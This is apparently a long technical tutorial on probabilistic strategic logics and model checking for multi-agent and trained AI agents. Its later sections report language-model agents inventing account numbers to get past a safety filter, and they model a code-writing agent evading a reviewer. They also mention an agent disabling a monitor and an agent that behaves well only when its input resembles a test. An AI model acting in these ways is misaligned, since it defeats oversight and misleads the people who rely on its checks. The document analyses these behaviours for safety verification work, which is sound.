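The bound in F≤45 counts steps. This is accurate only if every step takes the same time, which is often not the case when agents can delay each other. *Probabilistic timed ATL* combines coalitions and probability thresholds with clocks, so that

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F≤45 done]

means that agents 1 and 2 can finish within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.9, however many steps they take.

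Suppose each attempt at the job succeeds with probability 0.5 and the opponents choose how long it takes, between 10 and 12 seconds. If they always choose 12, only three attempts fit into 45 seconds, so the guaranteed probability is 0.875 and the formula is false. A model that counted every attempt as 10 seconds would allow four attempts and give a probability of 0.9375, so the requirement would wrongly pass.

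*Verification and control of turn-based probabilistic real-time games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2019) studies the models needed for such claims, and PRISM-games supports turn-based timed games. A common way to solve them is to let clocks take only whole-number values. This preserves the probabilities of reaching a target if the timing conditions use ≤ and ≥ with whole numbers and never compare two clocks. A smaller time unit can multiply the number of states, because a clock that runs to 45 seconds has 46 possible values in seconds but 45,001 in milliseconds.

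### A limit on the risk at each step

PATL also cannot limit the risk of each step separately. Zhang and colleagues write this requirement in their logic, PAMC, as

νZ. (safe ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥0.9 Z).

Here Z is a set of states, and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥0.9 Z means that coalition A can ensure, with probability at least 0.9, that the next state is in Z. νZ denotes the largest set whose states all satisfy the condition in brackets.

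A checker can start with all the safe states and repeatedly remove those that fail the condition. Suppose state s leads back to itself with probability 0.85, to state t with probability 0.1 and to an unsafe state with probability 0.05. State t is safe but leads to an unsafe state with probability 0.2. The first round removes t. The second removes s, because s now stays in the set with probability only 0.85. So s fails even though its immediate risk is 0.05, because it can lead to a state where the risk is too high.

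PAMC can't replace PATL because it cannot express every threshold on a whole run. But it is relatively fast to check, with a running time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential only in how deeply different kinds of fixed point alternate in the formula. Zhang and colleagues implemented it as ePMC-PAMC, a plugin for the model checker ePMC. A second tool, PAMCSolver, tests whether any system could satisfy a set of requirements, which can reveal contradictions before anyone builds a model. Nobody knows whether an algorithm for this test exists for PATL.

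### Why named strategies cost so much

PAMC and PATL take relatively little computation to check because each coalition operator allows a new choice of strategy, so a checker can solve one operator at a time. When several conditions share a strategy, the checker has to find a single strategy that satisfies them all. This problem can be undecidable, as Gerlach and colleagues prove using a known result about a single agent that has to find one strategy satisfying a PCTL formula. The formula's nested probability conditions all refer to that same strategy.

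Even without chance, checking ordinary strategy logic is *non-elementary*, according to *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023). This means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds its running time.

Restricting agents to memoryless strategies makes checking possible but can change the answer. If the doorway formula is true under this restriction, it is also true when the robots have memory, because robot 2 gains nothing from memory when it tries to cause a crash against a memoryless strategy of robot 1. If the formula is false, it may still be true when robot 1 can use memory. Claims about every equilibrium are even less reliable, because agents with memory may have additional equilibria.

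| Requirement | Logic | Cost of checking | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy meets several conditions | PSL | Undecidable with memory; for memoryless strategies, exponential space in the model and triply exponential in the formula | None reported |
| Compare separate plays | HyperSt² | Undecidable in general; decidable with bounded memory | None reported |
| Degree of responsibility | PATL+R, PATL-SR | PSPACE, for memoryless strategies and step limits | None reported; PRISM-games for small cases |
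| Hard budget or degrees of success | Aruta and colleagues' logic, without chance | Polynomial time for memoryless rules with fixed bounds | VITAMIN |
| Earlier success is better | Discounted strategy logic | PSPACE-complete for memoryless agents | PRISM-games, with a modified game |
| Real-time deadline | Probabilistic timed ATL | Grows with the range of clock values | PRISM-games, for turn-based games |
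| Risk limit at each step | PAMC | Polynomial in the model | ePMC-PAMC |

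## Checking what a reward-maximising agent will do

A coalition formula describes what an agent is able to do. A designer often also needs to predict what the agent will do if it pursues the reward in the model, and whether it will behave as intended. An analyst who uses the formula for one of these questions to answer another can approve a harmful system.

Suppose an agent acts once and has three options:

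| Action | Expected reward | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act honestly | 8 | 0 |
| Exploit a flaw | 10 | 0.3 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 |

Two rPATL formulas are true of this agent. It can get a reward of at least 10, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ R{r}≥10 [F end], and it can keep the probability of harm at zero, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ P≤0 [F harm]. These results are less reassuring than they may look, because the agent can't achieve both at once. It has to exploit the flaw to get that reward and refrain from exploiting it to avoid harm.

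No single strategy does both. If the agent exploits the flaw with probability λ and otherwise acts honestly, its expected reward is 8 + 2λ and the probability of harm is 0.3λ. An expected reward of at least 9 requires λ ≥ 0.5, which makes the probability of harm at least 0.15. Idling doesn't help, because it earns less than honest work and is no safer.

### Which query answers which question

| Question | How to answer it | Answer in the example |
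|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | A coalition formula | It can avoid all harm, and it can earn 10 |
| What would it do if it maximised its reward? | The highest reward, then the range of harm among strategies that earn it | It exploits the flaw, and harm has probability 0.3 |
| Does it gain by leaving the prescribed behaviour? | The highest reward minus the reward for behaving as prescribed | It gains 10 − 8 = 2 by not acting honestly |

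The gain from deviating measures only the agent's incentive to deviate, so it would still be 2 if the flaw were harmless. A gain of zero means that the prescribed strategy is one of the best for the agent, but other strategies may be equally good for the agent and worse for everyone else.

When several agents share a system, the analyst has to fix the others' prescribed strategies before computing an agent's highest reward, as in the check for a Nash equilibrium. An ordinary Rmax=? query assumes that the others try to minimise the agent's reward, which can hide a motive to deviate. Suppose an agent earns 5 when everyone follows the rules. If it breaks them, it earns 7 if the others keep following them, but only 3 if they try to minimise its reward. If they could also hold it to 4 when it follows the rules, the query returns 4. This is less than 5, so deviating appears to bring no benefit,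 although the agent would gain 2 by deviating while the others followed the rules.

### From the best reward to a range of harm

To predict how much harm a reward-maximising agent will cause, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Compute V, the highest expected reward.
2. Choose a tolerance ε for how far the agent may fall short of V.
3. Among all strategies with an expected reward of at least V − ε, find the highest and the lowest probability of harm.

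Step 3 needs a *multi-objective* query, which places several conditions on the same strategy. If only one agent has choices, the model is a Markov decision process and PRISM can answer all the queries. With ε = 0.1 they are:

```
R{"r"}max=? [ C ]
multi(Pmax=? [ F "harm" ], R{"r"}>=9.9 [ C ])
multi(Pmin=? [ F "harm" ], R{"r"}>=9.9 [ C ])
```

The answers are 10, 0.3 and 0.285, so every strategy whose reward is within 0.1 of the best is almost as harmful as one that always exploits the flaw.

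According to PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties*, a `multi` query checks by default whether *some* strategy meets the conditions. To show that no near-optimal strategy is dangerous, an analyst therefore has to check whether a dangerous one exists, for example with `multi(P>=0.05 [ F "harm" ], R{"r"}>=9.9 [ C ])`. A result of false means that none does.

The highest and lowest probabilities of harm can be far apart. Suppose the agent has another harmless option that earns 9.95. With ε = 0.01, the probability of harm is still between 0.24 and 0.3. With ε = 0.1, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, because the agent can now ignore the flaw while giving up very little reward. The outcome then depends on how precisely the agent optimises as well as on the reward.

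A large tolerance also allows rare sabotage. Suppose the designer removes the flaw, so that honest work is best with a reward of 8, but the agent can still choose an action that earns nothing and always causes harm. A strategy that chooses this action with probability ε/8 loses only ε in expected reward. With ε = 0.1, the highest probability of harm is therefore 0.0125. If the safety limit is one in a thousand, the analyst can confirm that the agent meets it only by assuming that the agent comes within 0.008 of the best reward.

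### Trade-off curves

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) distinguishes three kinds of multi-objective query. In the example, they work like this:

- An *achievability* query asks whether one strategy can meet all the thresholds, such as a reward of at least 9 with harm of at most 0.1. The answer is no.
- A *numerical* query optimises one quantity subject to limits on the rest. With harm of at most 0.1, the highest reward is about 8.67.
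- A *Pareto* query returns the whole trade-off curve, which contains the combinations where neither quantity can improve without making the other worse. Here it is the straight line from a reward of 8 with no harm to a reward of 10 with harm of 0.3.

The achievable combinations always form a convex set, because an agent that can achieve two of them can achieve any weighted average of the two by choosing randomly between them at the start. An agent that can't randomise can choose only among the three original actions. If it must earn at least 9, it has to exploit the flaw, and harm rises from 0.15 to 0.3.

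The curve shows a designer which outcomes are possible, but not which one an agent will choose. An agent that cares only about reward will choose the end with the most harm. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty w from the reward whenever harm occurs. The expected reward for exploiting the flaw is then 10 − 0.3w, which falls below the 8 for not exploiting it once w exceeds 6.67. The agent therefore always exploits the flaw if w is below this threshold and never does if w is above it. Whatever the penalty, a point in the middle of the curve is never the agent's only best choice, so a slight error in setting w can move the probability of harm from 0 to 0.3.

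For Markov decision processes, these queries are fairly cheap. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) answers achievability queries by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the model. In the example, the variables are the probabilities h, e and i of the honest, exploiting and idle actions, and the program is:

minimise 0.3e, subject to 8h + 10e ≥ 9, h + e + i = 1, and h, e, i ≥ 0.

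The solution is h = e = 0.5. In a model with many steps, the variables can represent the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Finding the exact trade-off curve may require too much computation, but the same paper shows how to approximate it in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

### When other players can interfere

In a game, both conditions have to go inside one coalition operator:

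⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ (R{r}≥9 [Fᶜ end] ∧ P≤0.15 [F harm]).

This formula belongs to multi-objective rPATL, which Šimaitis's thesis defines. It is true if the agent has a single strategy that meets both thresholds against every strategy of the other players.

The algorithm in the thesis is a form of value iteration that keeps a set of achievable combinations for each state instead of a single number. Suppose the agent will act in one of two rooms and can see which one it is in. In room 1, its options are the ones above. In room 2, honest work earns 7 without harm, and exploiting the flaw earns 9 with a 0.1 probability of harm. The highest reward it can guarantee depends on who chooses the room:

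| Who chooses the room | No harm | Harm at most 0.1 | Harm at most 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| A fair coin | 7.5 | 8.83 | 9.5 |
| An opponent | 7 | 8.67 | 9 |

If the agent chooses, the algorithm takes the union of the two rooms' sets and also includes all averages of their combinations. If an opponent chooses, the algorithm keeps only the combinations that are achievable in both rooms. If a coin decides, it averages one combination from each room. With harm limited to 0.1 overall, the agent does best by exploiting the flaw every time in room 2, where it earns more reward per unit of harm, and a third of the time in room 1.

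This method gives approximate answers for stopping games, which are certain to end. If the thresholds are 0.99 for success and 100 for energy, an answer of "true" guarantees only that some strategy achieves 0.99 − ε and 100 + ε. Šimaitis reports that a prototype handled models with up to 100,000 states.

Several facts about ordinary rPATL do not hold for multi-objective checking. Suppose a fair coin decides whether player 1 or player 2 gets to choose left or right, and player 1 wants the overall probability of "right" to be exactly 0.5. Player 1 has no strategy that ensures this, because player 2 can always respond with one that makes the probability something else. But player 2 has no strategy that prevents it either, because if player 2 goes right with probability q, player 1 can go right with probability 1 − q. So when a multi-objective check fails, there may be no single opposing strategy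 for the analyst to study.

Šimaitis also shows that the coalition may need infinite memory, that the problem is PSPACE-hard, and that it becomes undecidable if the coalition can't randomise. In 2013 it was an open question whether an algorithm exists for the general problem, and it still is. Brenguier and Forejt (2016), in *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games*, give an algorithm for stopping games with two total-reward objectives. They also point out that the approximate method can build larger and larger trade-off curves even when the final curve is small. Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games*, handle several reachability goals with an algorithm that the user can stop at any time to get the current curve and a bound on its error.

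The problem is easier when every condition is about an event being certain or merely possible. Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026), in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, prove that checking a conjunction of such conditions is PSPACE-complete when each is about reaching a target or staying safe. In this case, either the coalition or its opponents always have a winning strategy. This is no longer guaranteed when requirements also use "or" and mix both kinds of condition, and checking them is NEXPTIME-hard. These games can model a player who deviates while all the others try to punish it.

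One of their proofs also shows that separate formulas are enough when the events only need to be possible. If an agent can make each event possible with a different strategy, it can make them all possible at once by picking one of those strategies at random. This kind of mixing doesn't preserve the thresholds in the misleading pair of formulas at the start.

Predicting the highest probability of harm in a game takes more care than finding the lowest. Putting P≥h [F harm] inside the agent's coalition operator tests whether the agent can cause harm even if everyone else tries to prevent it. But a designer fears that the agent will secure its reward with a strategy that allows other agents' actions to cause an accident.

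To get an upper bound on the probability of harm, the analyst computes the reward V that the agent can guarantee, puts all the players into one coalition, and finds the highest probability of harm among strategies that earn the agent at least V − ε. Any strategy that guarantees the agent V − ε earns at least that much whatever the other players do, so the search includes every harmful outcome it could lead to. The merged model is a Markov decision process, which avoids the difficulties of multi-objective games, but the bound may be much too high.

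### Households that ignore the limit

In their household energy study, Chen and colleagues check whether agents gain by breaking a prescribed rule. In a microgrid, a neighbourhood meets its own demand from local sources such as wind and solar power, so it needs to avoid peaks in demand. When the distribution manager contacts a household, the probability that it has a job to run follows a daily demand curve.

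Under the rule, a household with a job starts it if the current cost is below an agreed limit, which was 1.5 in the study. Otherwise it starts the job with an agreed probability, Pstart. As before, a job's cost per step is the number of jobs running. Earlier simulations by the rule's designers had shown that if all households follow the rule, it reduces peak demand and total cost while still giving them good value.

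A household's value at each step is its running jobs divided by their cost, so when n households run one job each, each receives 1/n and together they receive 1. If a second household starts a job while the first is running one, the neighbourhood's total therefore stays at 1, with the second household gaining 1/2 and the first losing 1/2. The households together do best by spreading their jobs out, but a household acting alone has a reason to start its job at once.

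Chen and colleagues first assumed that everyone follows the rule, which leaves a purely random process, and looked for the best Pstart. According to Šimaitis's thesis, it falls from 1 with two households to 0.8 with three and 0.6 with six or seven. They then let a group C ignore the limit whenever it liked, while the households outside the group kept to the rule, and computed

(1/|C|) ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R{r_C}max=? [F⁰ time=max_time].

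Here r_C is the sum of the members' values, and dividing it by the size of the group gives the value per household. They ran the query for one deviating household, then two, and so on up to the whole neighbourhood.

Single households and small groups that ignored the limit got more per household than any larger group could. A household that made this comparison would abandon the rule, and so would its neighbours.

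The researchers then let the distribution manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit, so a household that kept overloading the network risked losing its own job. When they repeated the queries, full cooperation gave the highest value per household, and small groups could no longer do better by deviating.

The models had two to seven households, whereas the earlier simulations had up to 100,000. The small models show that the original rule has a weakness, but they are weaker evidence that the punishment works in a large neighbourhood, where cancelling one job per step might have little effect on any one offender.

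### A customer who stops paying

Šimaitis's thesis also contains a case where a reward-maximising strategy exposed a flaw that nobody had specified in advance. One customer requests services from three providers. Each provider keeps a trust score for the customer from 0 to 10, starting at 5. The score rises by one when the customer pays and, in one version, falls by two when it doesn't. A provider accepts a request if

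α × (its own score) + (1 − α) × (the other providers' average score)

is at least 5.

Šimaitis asked for the highest expected number of unpaid services out of k. With α = 0.5, the customer could pay for five and then receive any number free. This is possible because, under the formula, recommendations alone can still contribute 0.5 × 10 = 5 when a provider's own score has dropped to zero, which is enough for acceptance. With α = 0.8, they contribute at most 2.

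Šimaitis next queried the model for the strategy that minimised the customer's total cost. Prices fall as trust rises, and the best strategy was to pay only one provider. To see how this affected the providers, he fixed the strategy in the model and ran further queries on the result, which PRISM-games supports directly. For 20 services, the customer paid one provider nine times and never paid the other two. After a change that raised the price when providers' scores differed, the best strategy was to pay each of them three times.

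Fixing a computed strategy is easier than running a multi-objective query, and it also works in games. But it evaluates only one of the optimal strategies. Another strategy with the same cost might treat the providers differently, and only the range from a multi-objective query would show that difference.

### Sensors that share a limit

In Chen and colleagues' sensor network, the question is how well a group can do when the other sensors are faulty or hostile. The sensors have to agree on the best of three targets, whose qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If two communicating sensors disagree, both adopt the preference of one of them, chosen at random with weights equal to

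quality × confidenceᵞ.

Suppose one sensor prefers the best target with confidence 1, and another prefers the worst with confidence 2. With γ = 1, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the best target wins with probability 2/3. With γ = 2, both weights are 1 and the probability drops to 1/2. This helps to explain why Šimaitis found that a larger γ slows down agreement on the *best* target, although earlier simulations by others had found that it speeds up agreement. Rewarding quick agreement would therefore favour a larger γ, which makes sensors more likely to settle on the wrong target.

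When the designer controlled most or all of the sensors, the original algorithm was almost as fast as the best possible strategy, so deviating from it would save little time.

The energy result needs more caution. The finding that a single sensor recovers better than any larger coalition under an energy limit comes from the query

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F≤n ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ R{energy_C}<0.5 [Fᶜ all choose the best]],

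with energy in millijoules. In the early stages of recovery, pairs also did better than larger groups, and Chen and colleagues conclude that small coalitions can use resources more efficiently.

The formula supports a narrower conclusion. It makes larger coalitions share one limit, and it applies that limit only after the run reaches a state where the inner formula is true, so the energy the coalition uses to get there does not count. The query also measures only ability, so it gives no reason to expect that a sensor would prefer to leave a larger coalition.

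### What such a prediction assumes

The reward in the model has to match what the agent pursues. In the opening example, the prediction changes if honest work is worth 10.1 instead of 8, or if the agent expects a penalty of more than 6.67 for causing harm. If only half of all harm is detected, the penalty has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

Even the definition of a group's reward can decide the result. For the household study, Šimaitis's thesis words this definition differently from the article. Taken literally, the thesis's formula gives a group a reward of 1/n when n jobs are running, however many of those jobs belong to the group. Dividing that reward by the size of the group would then make small groups look better, regardless of what the households did.

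The check also assumes that the agent optimises. An agent that never discovers the flaw will not exploit it, and one that learned a bad habit may cause harm even when this lowers its reward. The tolerance ε allows only for small failures to optimise. If the agent's actual strategy is available, perhaps as a neural network, an analyst can check that strategy instead of assuming an optimal one.

Finally, the model has to include every action the agent could take. Omitting an action can only make the agent look less capable than it is, but it can make the predicted harm either too low or too high. If the agent in the example could also disable a monitor, earning 12 with a 0.6 probability of harm, the predicted harm would double. If it could instead earn 11 harmlessly, the predicted harm would fall to zero. In the microgrid study, households could deviate only by ignoring the limit. The punishment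 rule might do nothing to stop a household that split a job into several small ones or claimed a job it didn't have.

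## Applying the method to trained agents

The algorithms in the earlier sections need a finite game with listed states, actions and probabilities. A trained agent is a neural network, which turns numbers into a choice of action, or a language model, which turns one text into another. Neither contains a strategy written out state by state. An analyst can check such an agent by recording its choices throughout a model of its environment, estimating probabilities from past runs, or making a neural network part of the rules of a game. The analyst can also leave the agent unmodelled and limit what it can do.

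### Recording the agent's choices

In machine learning, a strategy is usually called a *policy*. Once the analyst fixes the policy, only chance remains, so the agent and its environment form a Markov chain, a purely random process. Given a model of the environment, the analyst can build this chain as follows:

1. Start from the initial state.
2. Present the state to the agent in the form it expects, and record the action it picks.
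3. Add only the states to which that action can lead, with their probabilities.
4. Repeat for every new state until no more appear.

The result is exact for that policy in that environment. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the method uses only its answers.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied this method to five small open language models. In one task, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee in the opposite corner without falling into one of four holes. A move goes in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise goes sideways. For each position, the software wrote a prompt with the rules and the agent's location, and a parser turned the model's reply into a move. The model checker Storm then computed the probability of falling into the water:

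| Policy | Probability of falling in | States reached |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0.18 | 14 |
| deepseek-r1:1.5b | 0.98 | 17 |
| llama3.2:3b | 0.97 | 17 |
| gemma3n:e4b | 0.96 | 17 |
| gemma3:4b | 0.96 | 17 |
| mistral:v0.3-7b | 0 | 4 |

The best possible policy on this map reaches the frisbee with probability 14/17, or about 0.82, so an agent with that policy would have a risk of 0.18.

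Mistral's perfect score is misleading. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, as it would if the model always output "up" and the agent slid back and forth along the top edge. The frisbee is six moves from the start, so an agent that visits only four cells never reaches it. A query about reaching the frisbee would have revealed this failure.

These models were small even for 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method also has limits that apply to any model. It covers only agents that choose actions from the current state alone, so for an agent that remembers its conversation, the state would have to include the whole conversation. Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. Slow answers are another obstacle, as the DeepSeek model took over four hours to produce its 17 states. *COOL-MC* (2026)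 applies the same approach to reinforcement-learning policies that schedule maintenance on a network of bridges.

### Fixing some agents and freeing the others

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extended the method to several trained agents. The state records whose turn it is, and the software queries that agent's network. In a game where three agents collect coins on a small grid, the trained agents collided with probability 0.36. For a simplified Pokémon battle near its end, the chain built from the agents' chosen actions had 6,720 states, whereas building a model with every possible choice ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. A full battle was too large for the method to handle within 24 hours.

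Such a result describes what happens if every agent follows its trained policy, not what one agent can guarantee against the rest. To find that guarantee, the analyst fixes only the coalition's policies and leaves the other agents' choices open, which produces a Markov decision process in which only the opponents optimise.

Suppose two robots meet at a junction. Robot 1 has learned always to go, and robot 2 has learned always to give way. If both go, they crash.

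| What the analyst fixes | Quantity computed | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies | Actual probability | 0 |
| Robot 1's policy | Highest that robot 2 can cause | 1 |
| Neither policy | Lowest that robot 1 can guarantee | 0 |

The first result does not cover what would happen if the owner replaced robot 2 with a different model. The last result shows that robot 1 could avoid every crash by waiting, so the problem is its training rather than the junction. If that figure were also high, retraining robot 1 would not help.

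When the opponents are freed, they can bring about states that the trained agents never reach together, and the analyst also has to query robot 1's network in all of those states.

Gross's method also replaces a randomised policy with its most likely action, which would be dangerous in a check against opponents. A rock-paper-scissors policy that plays rock 34% of the time and the others 33% each would become "always rock", which loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper.

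### Estimating probabilities from data

If no model of the environment exists, an analyst can estimate the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a as the number of recorded moves from s to s′ under a, divided by the number of times a was taken in s.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give an example from a household robot. From the state in which the robot is in the kitchen and the stove is off, the next state had the stove on in 31 of 184 records, or 16.8%. With n independent records, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) says that the interval

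frequency ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

misses the true probability with a chance of at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the half-width is 0.10, so the interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.27. He and Parker mention confidence intervals as a source for the intervals in their games. The final guarantee then holds with the stated confidence, provided that conditions don't change after the data collection.

A model with 1,000 such probabilities needs wider intervals if all of them are to be right at once. To keep the total chance of an error at 5%, each interval can have only a 0.00005 chance of missing the true probability. The half-width for the stove then rises to 0.17 and the lower bound falls to zero, which He and Parker's algorithm doesn't allow. Since the records show that the transition is possible, the analyst can use a small positive number instead, but the data don't determine how small it should be.

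### What the rocket study verified

Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, applied PATL to the Perun, an 11.5-metre suborbital rocket built by the Polish company SpaceForest. They counted transitions in data from test flights and the company's simulator. The rocket's two actions are keeping the engine running and shutting it off. A state is "good" if the rocket is close enough to its planned position, speed and orientation at that moment, for example within the equivalent of about 500 metres.

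They checked three properties with the model checker STV. The first was that the rocket can finish in a good state with probability at least p. The second was that it can, with probability at least p, always be in a good state when its engine is off. The results for p = 0.5, with full observation, depend on the length of the model's time step:

| Time step | States | Can finish in a good state | Good whenever the engine is off |
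|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1,102 | true | true |
| 0.5 s | 2,209 | false | false |
| 0.2 s | 5,602 | false | true |
| 0.1 s | 11,210 | no answer in 4 hours | false |

With p = 0.25 both properties were true wherever the check finished, and with p = 0.9 both were false. The second property changed from true to false and back as the time step shrank, although the rocket was the same. A finer model spreads the same data over more states, so each estimate rests on fewer records. A numerical query would have shown how close the values were to 0.5, and intervals would have shown whether there was enough data to tell which side of 0.5 they were on. The weather adds further uncertainty. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* points out that forecasting centres often give different probabilities of rain for the same place and time.

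The third property was that the rocket can, with probability at least p, finish either in a good state or with its engine off. This was true even for p = 0.9 with full observation, but only up to p = 0.5 when sensor readings were rounded to the nearest whole number. However, a rocket with its engine off satisfies this property wherever it comes down, and the definition of a good state doesn't use landing probabilities. So none of the three formulas directly limits the risk that motivated the study, which was landing in a prohibited area.

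A version of the model without probabilities satisfied all three properties at every time step. If that version treated the weather as an opponent, the rocket would have a strategy that works on every run, and the probabilistic version would return 1. The probabilistic version did not return 1, so the version without probabilities presumably lets the rocket choose between outcomes that should be left to chance.

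### Neural networks inside the game

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the term *neuro-symbolic* for systems that combine neural networks with conventional software, such as a self-driving car that classifies images with a network. In a game model of such a system, the network is part of the rules. It maps each physical situation, such as a distance or a speed, to one of a finite number of labels, and the players choose their actions based on these labels. A model checker can then treat infinitely many situations as one region if they have the same label and the same consequences.

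Suppose a car moves 10 metres per step, needs 12 metres to stop, and brakes when its network detects an obstacle. The network detects obstacles up to 25 metres away, except between 15 and 16 metres. A car that starts between 25 and 26 metres from an obstacle moves into this gap, doesn't brake, and is then too close to stop. Tests at every whole metre would miss the gap, but an analysis of whole regions of distances finds it. The probability of a crash is 0.1 if the starting distance is uniformly random between 25 and 35 metres, and 1 if an opponent controls the distance by choosing when to step into the road.

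The aircraft study described earlier takes this approach, fixing the networks that advise the pilots and leaving the pilots' choices free. Its result therefore shows what pilots can achieve with those networks, but doesn't show that the networks give good advice. The approach suits small networks best, because a large one can divide its inputs into an enormous number of regions.

### Blocking risky actions

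A *shield* is a program that stands between an agent and its environment and blocks actions that are too dangerous. An analyst can compute one from a turn-based game, without a model of the agent's policy:

1. For each state s, compute V(s) = ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ Pmin=? [F harm], the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee against everyone else.
2. For each action a, compute the risk that remains after taking it, Σ Δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′), summing over all next states s′.
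3. Block the action if this risk is above a limit λ.

If every action's risk is above the limit, the shield allows the one with the lowest risk. The shield can also operate during training, when an agent tries actions at random.

With λ = 0, no sequence of allowed actions can cause harm if the agent starts in a state with no risk, because every allowed action leads only to other states with no risk. With a higher limit, risk can add up over the run. Suppose a delivery robot can take a safe ramp or a short cut with a 0.02 risk of a fall. A shield with λ = 0.05 allows the short cut every time, because the robot could always use the ramp afterwards. Over 50 deliveries by the short cut, the probability of at least one fall is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.64. To limit the total risk, the analyst can store the remaining risk allowance in the state and reduce it with each risky action.

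ProbGuard is a related system for language-model agents, but it uses a Markov chain instead of a game. Wang and colleagues describe each situation by a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on", and learn the transition probabilities from the agent's past runs. While the agent works, ProbGuard computes the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. In household tasks, prompting the agent again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with prompting. In driving scenarios, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds ahead without false alarms.

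ProbGuard applies its threshold to what the agent will probably do, whereas a shield applies its limit to what the agent can still guarantee. An agent that is likely to reach an unsafe state but could easily avoid it would trigger ProbGuard, while a shield would not intervene until the next action was itself too risky. ProbGuard's estimate also assumes that the agent will behave as it did in the past, which may no longer be true after an intervention.

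Blocking actions can also make a task impossible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a filter stopped up to 94% of the forbidden actions of language-model agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the filter blocked the legitimate route, the agents made up identifiers such as account numbers to get around it. The study used two open-weight models, and nobody has replicated it. With a shield computed from a game, the analyst can test beforehand whether the agent can still complete the task by removing the blocked actions from the game model and then checking ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F done].

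### Language-model agents

Nobody appears to have published an rPATL check of a frontier language model. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only two verified systems with several agents, and both merged the agents into a single automaton. Neither used ATL or a game-theoretic solution concept. The review doesn't cover the internal work of AI companies, so unpublished checks may exist.

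*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known work that uses strategic logics to check whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Its own software checks individual messages while the agents negotiate, because a proof about every possible state would be impractical in a live system. Other work comes close in different ways:

- *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) represents a language model's output as a Markov chain in PRISM. No other player is involved.
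- *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) uses a language model to propose natural strategies, which a verifier then checks. The language model helps with the verification and is not the agent under test.
- *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) includes turn-based stochastic games and rPATL among its definitions.

Language-model agents usually can't observe each other's internal reasoning. Dantas and colleagues note that checking ATL is undecidable in this setting if the agents remember everything. A practical alternative is to model the procedure the agents follow and leave out the text they write.

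For example, suppose one agent writes changes to a program and another reviews them. The reviewer caught 95% of harmful changes in tests, and the writer may submit three times. The analyst leaves the writer free to choose its strategy but fixes the reviewer's behaviour, because a free reviewer could satisfy any safety formula by rejecting everything. The query ⟨⟨writer⟩⟩ Pmax=? [F harmful_change_accepted] then returns 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. If two such reviewers must both approve and their errors are independent, it returns about 0.0075. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always miss the same changes, the result is still about 0.14.

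Even these figures hold only if the 95% rate applies to changes designed to get past the reviewer. If the writer can find changes that the reviewer always misses, the analyst should model detection as the writer's choice rather than as a random event, and the answer becomes 1.

### When the model omits an action

The most obvious objection to all these checks is that the model may leave out the action that matters. The agents in the filter study invented account numbers, but a model of a customer-service agent might include only actions such as looking up an account or issuing a refund.

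The best way to ensure that the model includes every action the agent can take is to make the agent act only through an interface that accepts the modelled actions and rejects all others. The check then depends on the interface having no flaws, but an interface is smaller and more familiar to verify than a language model. Where such an interface is impossible, the analyst can give the opponent a move to every state not known to be unreachable. This is safe but often too pessimistic to be useful. Comparing logs with the model also helps, because a single recorded transition that the model excludes shows that the model is wrong.

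### When the agent pursues something other than its reward

Maximising a trained agent's training reward in the model may not predict its behaviour. Training selects policies that earned a high reward in the training situations, and different policies can do equally well there.

Suppose a robot learns to reach a charger that is always in the north-east corner during training. The policies "go to the charger" and "go to the north-east corner" then earn the same reward. After deployment, the charger is somewhere else 20% of the time. The result of an Rmax=? query is based on the first policy, under which the robot always reaches the charger, but a robot that learned the second policy reaches it only 80% of the time.

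Recording the agent's choices avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about the agent's goals. If the model includes the other positions of the charger, the check returns 0.8. But the agent must also behave the same way in the check as it does in use. Gross and colleagues' results apply to one wording of the prompt, and a model might answer differently if the prompt were reworded. An agent that behaves well only when its input resembles a test would pass the check and still be dangerous.

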